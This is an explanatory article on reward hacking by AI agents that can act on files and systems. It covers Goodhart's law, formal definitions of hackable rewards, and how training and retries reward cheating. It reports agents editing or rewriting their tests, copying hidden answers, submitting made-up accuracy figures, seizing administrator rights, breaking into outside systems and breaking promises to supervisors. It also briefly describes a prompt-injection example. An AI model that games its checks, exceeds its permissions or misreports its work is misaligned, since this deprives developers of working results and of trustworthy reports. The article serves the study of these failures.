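# Reward hacking by AI agents that can execute their own actions

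## Agents, measures of success and the authority to act

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving the goal the score stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, using a numerical reward to make the behaviour that earned it more likely. Many of the best-known early cases come from video games and simulated robots, where a hacked score did little harm. Companies now also use large language models as agents, which edit files, run programs and call online services with little supervision. This widens the problem, because the files an agent can edit may include the ones that compute its score.

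### A coding agent and its loop

Suppose a developer maintains a program that prints invoices, and three of its automated tests fail. Each test is a short piece of code that feeds the program a known input and checks the output. The developer tells a coding agent to make the failing tests pass, then leaves while it works.

The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text; on its own it cannot open a file. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which runs the loop, carries out the actions the model requests and enforces permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the invoice project it would go roughly like this:

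1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's request, a list of the tools the model can call, and a description of which folders are open to changes and whether there is network access.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a run of the test suite.
3. The harness runs the tests and appends the output to the prompt: three failures, each with the total the test expected and the total the program printed.
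4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now requests the file that calculates tax. Later rounds bring an edit to that file and another run of the tests.

The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call, such as a note that the rounding error is gone and all tests pass. Bolin points out that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and that the main product is often the changed code on the developer's machine, while the closing message only signals that the work is over.

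In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reduce the loop to planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system without it as an agent. The loop lets an agent adapt its course to the results of its earlier actions. In the invoice project, the model requested the tax file because of what the first test run had shown.

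In the same loop, the model could instead have requested an edit to the three tests so that they expected the wrong totals. The developer would have come back from lunch to the same message that every test had passed.

### The measure and the pressure on it

The developer wants a program that bills customers correctly. Checking every possible invoice is impractical, so the developer uses the number of tests that pass as a stand-in. That number is the measure, also called the proxy reward in the research literature. The evaluator is whatever produces the measure. In the invoice project, it is the test suite together with the program that runs it. In other projects, it may be a person who rates answers, or a second model.

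In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the proxy gap as $\Delta = r^* - \tilde{r}$, where $r^*(x,y)$ is the true worth of an output $y$ on a task $x$ and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ is its measured score. The measure is faulty whenever it fails to rank outputs in order of true worth. Suppose an agent can make all tests pass either by repairing the program ($y_1$) or by rewriting the tests ($y_2$). Then $\tilde{r}(x,y_1) = \tilde{r}(x,y_2)$, although $r^*(x,y_1) > r^*(x,y_2)$. Wang and colleagues attribute such ties to compression, in which an evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours get the same score. Selection by score then tends to favour whichever behaviour takes less effort to produce.

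Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs only where pursuing the measure makes true performance worse. Rewriting the three tests might leave the invoices as wrong as before, and so not meet this definition. It would still be reward hacking in the ordinary, broader sense, because the score rose without any progress toward the goal.

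A tie in score between good and bad outputs does no harm until something selects among them by score. This selection is called optimisation pressure, and for a coding agent it has two sources. The first is training, where developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program such as a set of unit tests grades each attempt, and training makes the high-graded behaviour more likely. Reid and colleagues credit targeted training of this sort with much of the recent improvement in agents, and they note that software suits it unusually well because a computer can check the output and errors surface fast. The second source is the run itself. If the developer tells the agent to continue until the tests pass, it tries again after each failure and stops only when an attempt passes. These retries select for a high score even though the model's weights don't change.

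### What an agent can do without asking

Execution authority is what an agent can read, change, run, send or spend without another party's approval. In the invoice project, the agent can read the source code, the tests and anything else the harness leaves accessible on the disk, which might include a finished solution. It can change the source files and, unless someone has locked them, the test files. It may be able to run only the test suite, or any command. It sends something whenever data leaves the machine, as in a web request, an email or code published to a shared repository. Authority to spend is the least common kind in a coding job, but an agent has some if it can rent computing power or call a paid service.

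The five overlap a good deal. Permission to run any command includes most of the others, because a command can read, alter or transmit whatever the user account that runs it can.

An agent has the authority to act only if it can act "without another party's assent". If the harness holds each edit until the developer approves it, the agent can propose edits, but the developer keeps the authority to make them. A sentence in the prompt asking the model to leave the tests alone may well change what the model does, but it doesn't remove the authority to edit them, because the harness would still carry out the edit if the model requested it.

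An agent's authority also adds up across its tools. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, a walled-off area that limits file and network access, applies only to the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A developer who checks only the sandbox settings may misjudge what the agent can reach.

### From Goodhart's law to the boat race

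Concern about measures of success predates concern about agents. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in machine learning. Early in training, high scores and real quality go together. Strong optimisation then pushes a model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and for these the score no longer reflects quality.

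*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named reward hacking as one of five research problems and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it is instead rewarded for using cleaning supplies, on the grounds that clean offices use more bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The paper argued that such failures have general causes and are not just mistakes by individual designers. One cause that applies directly to agents is that a reward has to exist physically, in a sensor or a piece of software, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could alter that sensor or software instead of doing the task. The paper also listed growing autonomy among the trends that would make accidents more serious, because a system with direct control can do harm that people are unable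 to correct, while one that only makes recommendations has limited power to do harm.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect racing skill. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

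*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, points out that the boat's scoring rule would probably have done no damage if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the rule alone.

The boat, however, could only drive and had no access to the scoreboard. In *Specification gaming*, which drew on a list of around 60 examples, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observed that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. They thought this assumption held for an agent in a sealed simulation but not for one acting in the real world, where the reward function is stored on a computer like any other file. Their extreme example was a hypothetical, very advanced system that takes over the machine it runs on. The agent in the invoice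 project could reach its tests without doing that, because they sit in a folder next to the code.

### Accidents, planted instructions and reward hacking

People use "reward hacking" loosely for almost anything alarming that an agent does. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the behaviour raised the measure without serving the goal, and whether selection by that measure, in training or through retries, would favour the behaviour. Both questions can be answered without knowing what the agent intended. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which in narrow engineering terms has worked rather well.

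In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, erased the company's live database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. The details don't support the word "rogue", which suggests that the agent had some aim of its own. The incident summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. The evidence about the cause is thin, because the summary is AI-generated and Computing's account relies on the founder's post, but neither account mentions any score that the deletion improved.

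A second deletion, from late July 2026, is easier to classify. According to the AI Incident Database, a developer gave an agent unrestricted access to a live database, and a command meant for a disposable test database ran on the live one. Prisma, the company behind the database tool involved, explained that the tool empties its scratch database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt, so one wrong address in the settings is enough to erase real data. Both deletions are accidents in the everyday sense, errors that no measure rewarded. Amodei and colleagues use "accident" more widely, for any unintended harm from a badly designed system, and count reward hacking as one variety. The same deletion would be reward hacking if an agent had emptied the invoice database because a failing test passes when there are no invoices to check.

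In prompt injection, an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has planted in text it reads, such as a web page. For example, a coding agent looks up an error message, finds a page with a line telling AI agents to upload the project's passwords to some address, and does so. The agent's loop makes this possible because the harness puts the output of every tool into the same prompt as the developer's request. Labels mark where each piece of text came from, but the attack works if the model treats the planted line as an instruction anyway. The upload serves an outsider's purpose and does nothing for the test score. Even if the planted line told the agent to delete the failing tests, this would still be prompt injection, because the attacker's text would cause the behaviour. A better measure of success does nothing against prompt injection, but narrower authority limits the damage from an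 injected instruction, an accident or a hacked score.

A chatbot that flatters its raters is reward hacking, even if flattery looks harmless compared with deleting a database. Raters tend to score agreeable answers higher, so training makes the chatbot more likely to agree, and it ends up endorsing false claims. Wang and colleagues group this habit, known as sycophancy, with the exploitation of surface features that correlate with high ratings. Sycophancy requires almost no authority to act, only the ability to send words to a person. A robot claw in a 2017 experiment needed about as little authority. It was supposed to grasp an object while a human judge watched on a screen. According to Dharna and colleagues, the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

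The last case is the agent that edits its own tests. The pass count rises while the invoices stay wrong, and retrying until the tests pass would favour this behaviour, so it is reward hacking. Unlike flattery, it depends on authority, since an agent without write access to the test files could not do it. Reward hacking thus includes exploiting a flaw in the measure, as the chatbot does, using leaked answers that the agent was meant to work out, and tampering with the evaluator, as this agent does by editing the tests. Some edits to tests are legitimate. If one of the three failing tests still uses last year's tax rate, correcting it is part of the job. The pass count is the same in both cases, so the developer has to look at the edit to tell them apart.

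Pressure and authority can therefore vary separately, as the table shows. "Weak" pressure means that nothing in the current task rewards one particular score. The term is relative, since reinforcement learning has shaped nearly every model now used as an agent.

| | Narrow authority | Wide authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong optimisation pressure** | The boat-racing agent: trained hard on the game's score, able only to drive | The coding agent: told to continue until the tests pass, and able to edit them |
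| **Weak optimisation pressure** | A model that suggests one fix, which the developer reads and applies by hand | The PocketOS agent: on a routine task, able to delete live data and backups |

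## Why authority to act makes a measure easier to exploit

An agent with more permissions has more ways to raise its score, some of which will have nothing to do with the task. It is harder to say exactly what a new permission changes and when an agent will take advantage of it.

### Producing, reading and changing

Gaming takes the least authority, because the agent only has to produce an output that the evaluator scores too highly. The agent in CoastRunners did this just by steering a boat, and a chatbot can do it by writing flattering replies.

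An agent can exploit leaked answers only if it has the authority to read them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in a sandbox and logged every file they opened. One task was to pick out matching records from a 50-megabyte service log, which takes about eight tool calls when done as intended. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found a file of precomputed answers that the task description didn't mention and copied them in two calls. Agents also read tests that the designers had held back. In one setting of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), the model glm-5.2 did so in 22 of 88 runs.

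An agent can tamper only with what it has the authority to change. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a training experiment in which researchers gave a model write access to its own evaluator so that they could study reward hacking in a clean setting. The model learned to rewrite the test function so that any solution passed. The researchers acknowledge that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler than the remedy they were developing.

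An agent can hack a reward just by producing output, but to tamper with the reward, it needs authority to change the evaluator or the data the evaluator uses.

The boundaries between these categories are sometimes unclear. A coding agent that hard-codes the answers to tests the developer showed it is gaming, because the test suite covers too few cases, but the same code is the product of leakage if the developer meant to keep those tests secret. Being able to read the checking program also makes gaming easier. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, worked out what it failed to check, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file. The submission passed every automated check, and only a separate recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

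A human evaluator complicates the claim about tampering. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people have to observe an agent's behaviour before they can rate it, so the behaviour can influence the person as well as the rating. For example, a recommender system might earn more "likes" by making its users more emotional. Similarly, an agent that writes to its rater can slightly influence the rater through its text. If that counts as tampering, an agent needs only the authority to send text to do it.

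### When is a measure hackable?

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies by two rewards, one standing for the true goal and the other for the measure. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the first, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same under the second. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

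$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Ties don't count.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the measure counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would prefer the two clean rooms, so the measure is hackable. A measure that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it is unhackable because no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than a larger set.

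For most purposes, a designer cannot prevent hacking just by choosing carefully what to leave out of the measure. Skalse and colleagues studied the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. They proved that over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A measure that distinguishes between policies is therefore hackable if it ranks them even slightly differently from the goal.

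The simplest version of the proof uses policies that toss a weighted coin once and then stick with the result:

1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best by both, and some other policy is worst by both.
2. Blend these two, following the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the blend's value rises steadily from worst to best under both rewards.
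3. Take any other policy. By the true reward it equals the blend at some $\lambda = \alpha$, and by the measure it equals the blend at some $\lambda = \beta$.
4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the blend halfway between them beats the policy by one reward and loses to it by the other. That is a hackable pair, which contradicts step 1. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

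The same result holds for policies that decide afresh at every step, though the argument is more geometric. It also holds within the narrower set of policies that come close to maximising the measure.

The result is more favorable for finite sets of policies. If a finite set contains at least two policies that differ in how often they take each action in each state, then for any true reward there is an unhackable measure that doesn't rank all the policies equally. The theorem establishes that such a measure exists, but the developer of an invoice program can't use it to determine whether the pass count is one.

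Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a measure as hackable if some policy scores badly on it but does enormous good, just as it would if a policy scored well but did harm. They consider the first case unlikely, giving the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable measure won't necessarily be hacked, because bad policies may exist without an optimiser ever finding them. Still, they conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the possible policies, limiting the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

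### New permissions as new policies

Under this definition, giving an agent more permissions can create hackable pairs of policies but can't remove any. New permissions add policies to the set available to the agent. Any hackable pair already in the set stays there, so the rewards remain hackable, and the new policies may form more hackable pairs with one another or with the old ones.

Applying this argument to an agent treats a new permission as adding policies to those the agent already had. This assumes that every old policy remains available and earns what it did before under both rewards. Granting write access to a test file normally meets this condition, because the agent can have the access and not use it. But if the developer also starts reviewing every change, the old policies' scores change, and a trick that used to pass may now fail. The rewards then differ before and after the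 permission is granted, so the argument can't be used to compare the two situations.

Having more ways to cheat does not necessarily make an agent more likely to cheat. Network access gives an agent new ways to find leaked answers, but it also helps with honest work, such as looking up this year's tax rate. If honest work becomes much easier, an agent under pressure to score well may cheat less than before.

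### A worked example with invented numbers

The agent repairing the invoice program could follow one of three policies. The numbers here are invented. Honest repair makes the tests pass 60% of the time, hard-coding the answers to visible tests 80%, and editing the tests 100%. Only honest repair is useful to the developer. If the tests are hidden, the agent can't read or edit them, and hard-coding has to rely on guesses, which pass 5% of the time.

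| | Full access | Read-only tests | Hidden tests | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Hard-coding | 80% | 80% | 5% | None |
| Editing the tests | 100% | Unavailable | Unavailable | None |
| **Highest score** | **Editing the tests** | **Hard-coding** | **Honest repair** | |

When an agent can read and edit the tests, selecting by score favours editing them. Making the tests read-only prevents this, but selection then favours hard-coding the expected outputs. This still gives the developer nothing useful, although the tests remain intact for the next attempt. Selection favours fixing the code only when the tests are hidden from the agent.

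As the restrictions tighten, the winning score falls from 100% to 80% to 60%, while the share of runs that produce a working repair stays at 0% for the first two levels and rises to 60% at the third. A manager who watched only the pass rate would conclude that each restriction had made the agent worse.

By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the rewards are hackable with full access and with read-only tests, because honest repair has the highest value but not the highest score. With hidden tests, score and value rank the two remaining policies in the same order. The same is true of random mixtures of the two, since shifting probability towards honest repair raises both score and value.

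In this example, the effect of strong selection for score also depends on how much authority the agent has. With full access, an agent that picked a policy at random would choose honest repair a third of the time and produce a working program in 20% of runs. Strong selection reduces this to zero. Hiding the tests narrows the agent's authority and leaves two policies. A random choice between them produces a working program in 30% of runs, and strong selection raises this to 60%.

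Hidden tests don't always remove the incentive to hard-code. If the job were so hard that honest repair passed only 3% of the time, hard-coding guessed answers would pass more often. Thaman found a broadly similar pattern, in which models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

### Paths from an action to its reward

The table shows which policy wins, but not how editing the tests produces its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent anything else that matters. Arrows show what can causally affect what.

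Under this definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase the reward it observes. In a diagram, that thing must therefore lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The invoice project has two such paths. In the first, the agent's edit improves the program, the program passes more tests, and the score rises. In the second, the agent edits the tests, and the score rises without any improvement to the program. The developer wants the agent to use only the first path.

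If there is no path, no such goal exists, but a path can be present without such a goal because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, if all the tests already pass, the agent gains nothing by rewriting them, even though the path through the test files is still there.

Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get this corrected by visiting the user. It can also visit two other squares that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both values to +1 and then collecting everything. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, as when a self-driving car exploits a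 fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The car leaves the rule for giving reward intact but supplies it with false information.

Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering. For example, a test suite might include a check that nobody has altered it. An agent that edits the tests and evades this check has both tampered with the evaluator and exploited a flaw in the measure. It is easier to establish what authority the agent needed, which in this case was write access to the tests.

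Taking away an agent's write access stops its edits from changing the tests. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this isolation to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way round most defences. They prefer rewards that leave an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

### Do more tools always make it worse?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a much stronger claim, that the problem necessarily grows as agents gain tools. They borrow their method from the economics of employment contracts, where workers shift effort towards the tasks that an employer can measure. They start from five axioms:

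1. The quality of an agent's work has several dimensions. Call the number $N$.
2. The evaluator covers only $K$ of these, with $K < N$.
3. The agent's effort responds to how it is evaluated.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
5. With $T$ tools that work in combination, $N$ is at least $T + \alpha\,T(T-1)/2$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive fraction of the possible pairs of tools.

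Wang and Huang prove from the first four assumptions that an agent will put too little effort into some of the dimensions the evaluator misses. The proof also assumes that the agent gives weight $\lambda$ to the evaluator's reward for each dimension and $1-\lambda$ to the dimension's true worth. A dimension the evaluator misses therefore counts for only $1-\lambda$ of its true worth. Wang and Huang call the outcome an equilibrium because it doesn't depend on any particular bug. If the evaluator starts to cover another dimension, the agent shifts its effort again, but still puts too little into whatever remains uncovered.

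The theorem guarantees a loss but doesn't give its size. Suppose correct totals and readable code are equally valuable, but the evaluator sees only the totals. If $\lambda$ is one half, the totals are rewarded at their true worth, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into totals when 50% would be best. The combined value falls by about 5%, which many employers would accept. The model also describes neglect more than cheating, since nothing in it corresponds to a copied answer or an edited test.

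Under the fifth axiom, the number of dimensions grows with the number of tools. The axiom reflects the idea that each tool can go wrong by itself and each pair can go wrong in combination, for instance when an agent feeds the output of one tool wrongly into another. Suppose that half of all pairs interact and that the evaluator covers one dimension per tool. With 4 tools there are at least 7 dimensions, so the evaluator covers at most 57% of them. That maximum falls to 17% with 20 tools and 4% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

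The result about tools depends on $\alpha$ staying fixed as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by ruling out $\alpha = 0$, where no tools interact and there would be little point in combining them. But this leaves out a middle case, in which each new tool interacts with only five or so of the others. A calendar tool and a compiler, for example, may never interact. The number of interactions then grows in proportion to the number of tools, and an evaluation budget that grows at the same rate can keep up. Wang and Huang concede that $N$ depends on how an analyst divides up quality, but reply that the choice doesn't matter as long as $K < N$. That reply works for the result about neglected effort, but not for the result about tools, which depends on how fast $N$ grows.

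Wang and Huang give an even weaker answer to the objection that a single evaluator could judge the finished job as a whole, without listing every interaction. They reply that a single score is one dimension of feedback, so almost all of quality goes unchecked. But a single score could in principle equal the true worth of the work, and an agent that maximised it would then do exactly what the developer wanted. The score has to depend on the right things, and counting an evaluator's outputs doesn't show whether it does.

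The number of tools is also a poor guide to authority. One tool that runs any command gives an agent more power over its evaluator than fifty tools that can each only look up a fact. Wang and Huang suggest testing their theory by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the quality of whatever the evaluator ignores. They leave this prediction for others to check. They also conjecture that beyond some level of ability, agents will start to produce work that is harder to evaluate, though they say they haven't proved it. Even this conjecture excludes changes to the evaluator's code, so their results don't cover the case of the edited tests.

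The theorem is best taken as a reason to expect blind spots in any evaluator of complicated work. The claim that tools make these blind spots grow without limit depends on an assumption about how tools interact, which may not hold for real sets of tools.

### The argument in four premises

A more modest argument needs neither a law about tools nor a proof about all possible policies. Reward hacking is to be expected when four things hold together:

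1. The measure departs from the goal somewhere, so that some behaviour scores higher than honest work and is worth less.
2. The system searches for high scores, through training, retries or both.
3. The agent's authority puts that departure within reach.
4. Nobody catches the behaviour before it pays.

The first premise is very hard to avoid for any substantial task. The theorem about stochastic policies nearly guarantees that the measure and the goal disagree somewhere, although the disagreement might be among policies that no real agent would follow.

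Optimising a faulty measure harder can backfire, but it does not always do so. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happens by generating small artificial environments, pairing true rewards with imperfect ones, and increasing the optimisation pressure step by step. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and later fell in 19.3% of cases, which is often enough to worry about.

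Their explanation is geometric. If each possible policy is described by how often it takes every action, the policies together fill a many-sided solid, and the measure and the true reward each increase in some direction through it. If those directions are less than a right angle apart, raising the measure also raises the true reward at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. The new direction still raises the measure, but it may lower the true reward. Stronger optimization reaches more faces, which gives this more chances to happen. The 19.3% figure comes from toy environments and depends on how the researchers sampled their rewards, so it is not an estimate for coding agents.

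Permissions matter for the third premise. An agent that can only produce output can still use it to exploit some flaws in the measure. If the agent also has read access, it can look up answers and tests, and with write access it can change the evaluator itself. When Thaman closed off some of these opportunities, exploits fell by 87.7%.

As for the fourth, the invented numbers show roughly how much cheating a reviewer must catch. If the agent has full access and any attempt caught cheating scores zero, editing the tests scores less on average than honest repair only when the reviewer catches more than 40% of edits. For hard-coding, the threshold is 25%. A reviewer could therefore miss more than half of all edited tests and honest repair would still be the best policy, provided the penalty is applied during training. If someone discovers the cheating after training has finished, the training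 has already made it more likely.

A defence needs to break only one of the four premises, because the argument depends on all of them. Even if all four hold, reward hacking isn't certain, since a search can miss an exploit that exists.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

One objection to the second premise is that training can select for high scores without producing an agent that wants them. Turner (2022) argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the common training methods he discusses, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The process doesn't require the agent to think about reward, let alone prefer it to a clean floor.

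Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that care above all about reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care above all about their genetic fitness. He adds that training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably comes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red things. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose the reward over completing the task if it could have only one, and he sees no good reason to expect such an agent by default. He also noted that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when the agent starts out as a pretrained language model, as nearly all the agents discussed here do.

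The four-premise argument still holds even if Turner is entirely right, because its second premise is about the search, not the agent's motives. If a coding agent happens to skip a difficult test during training and gets a passing grade, it becomes more likely to skip difficult tests. It can keep this habit without knowing that rewards exist, just as the boat in CoastRunners presumably had no concept of points.

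*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some evidence on the separate question of whether language models seek reward. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that serves its grader acts like one that serves its developer as long as the grader and developer want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader and developer want different things. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference in behaviour between the copies reflects whom the model follows.

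The tests used intermediate versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Preferences about harmless matters of coding style showed a similar trend. Over the course of training, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

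The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit their own unit tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the gpt-oss model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

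This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its grader. But it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. It also doesn't refute Turner. The promise test comes close to his criterion, since the late version usually kept its word and gave up on the task when it thought the grader wanted that. But his claim was about what agents value intrinsically and above all else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that pursues it for another purpose.

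An agent may get a permission it never had in training, such as write access to a test file. If it has only learned habits, it will repeat the exploits that training strengthened, and may well leave the file alone. But if it has learned to work out what its grader rewards, it can look for ways to get that reward using any permission it has, including ones that nobody thought to test.

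## How agents come to cheat, in training and while they run

A habit that training strengthens stays with the model in every later job, while a trick that an agent finds by retrying during a run normally lasts only as long as the agent's prompt.

### What training strengthens

Much of the public evidence about training comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. The month before, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then reviewed millions of records of earlier training and testing, including the models' written reasoning, and the report presents its findings.

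In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own, which is a reasonable way to work out what a program does. But the agent found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the original, which it copied into its submission. The copy earned a reward, so training made this sort of behaviour more likely.

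Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that the post's "updated" time showed a particular moment. The site had no setting for this. The agent explored its surroundings, found that it could take administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It got its reward too. This case fits less neatly under reward hacking, because the post ended up with the time the task demanded. The problem was that the agent used control nobody had meant to give it. Because the reward depended only on the result, training strengthened the search for extra authority along with everything else the agent had done to succeed.

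OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks. Some began leaving notes for one another in shared systems. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the agents picked up the habit of sharing while training with an official collaboration tool, where it helps.

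In most cases of cheating, the agent simply found the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI concedes that the line between cheating and an acceptable shortcut is hard to draw, because a shortcut is often what the user wants. For example, a developer would be pleased if an agent found last year's fix for the same rounding error, but a test designer would call that leakage.

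Reinforcement would make cheating increase over training, but growing skill could too, since a better agent finds more flaws to exploit. In the two cases above, the reward is on record, so reinforcement is hard to doubt, but it is less clear how much of the overall rise it explains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for a similar pattern after four incidents in which its models got into outside systems during security tests. It was particularly worried about what it calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found examples in its reinforcement learning records, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause.

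A model can also apply what it learns about rewards to tasks that have nothing to do with code. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of the model they studied for a random odd number. The prompt also contained an apparently stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Why broken tasks teach cheating

The agent with the social media post had no permitted way to finish its task, and training sets accidentally include other tasks like this. In May 2026, for example, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it was not allowed to access. OpenAI tries to fix these tasks, but says it is hard to catch them all because of unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of training.

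In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt's advantage, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, is its reward $r_i$ minus the average reward $\bar{r}$ of all the attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that works properly, earning 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Six attempts pass honestly, one passes by cheating, and three fail. The average reward is 0.7, so each pass has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.3, and training strengthens the cheat and each of the six honest solutions equally. Now suppose the task is broken, so that nine honest attempts fail and one cheat passes. The average is 0.1, so the cheat's advantage is 0.9 and each honest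 attempt's is −0.1. Training now pushes the model towards the cheat three times as strongly, and there are no honest successes to strengthen alongside it. If one of the nine honest attempts had stopped and correctly reported that the task was impossible, training would discourage that too.

If none of the ten attempts cheats, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A broken task can therefore remain in a training set without affecting the model until an agent finds a way to cheat on it.

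Trainers who know which tasks are broken could reward agents for honestly reporting failure, but they might as well fix the tasks. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

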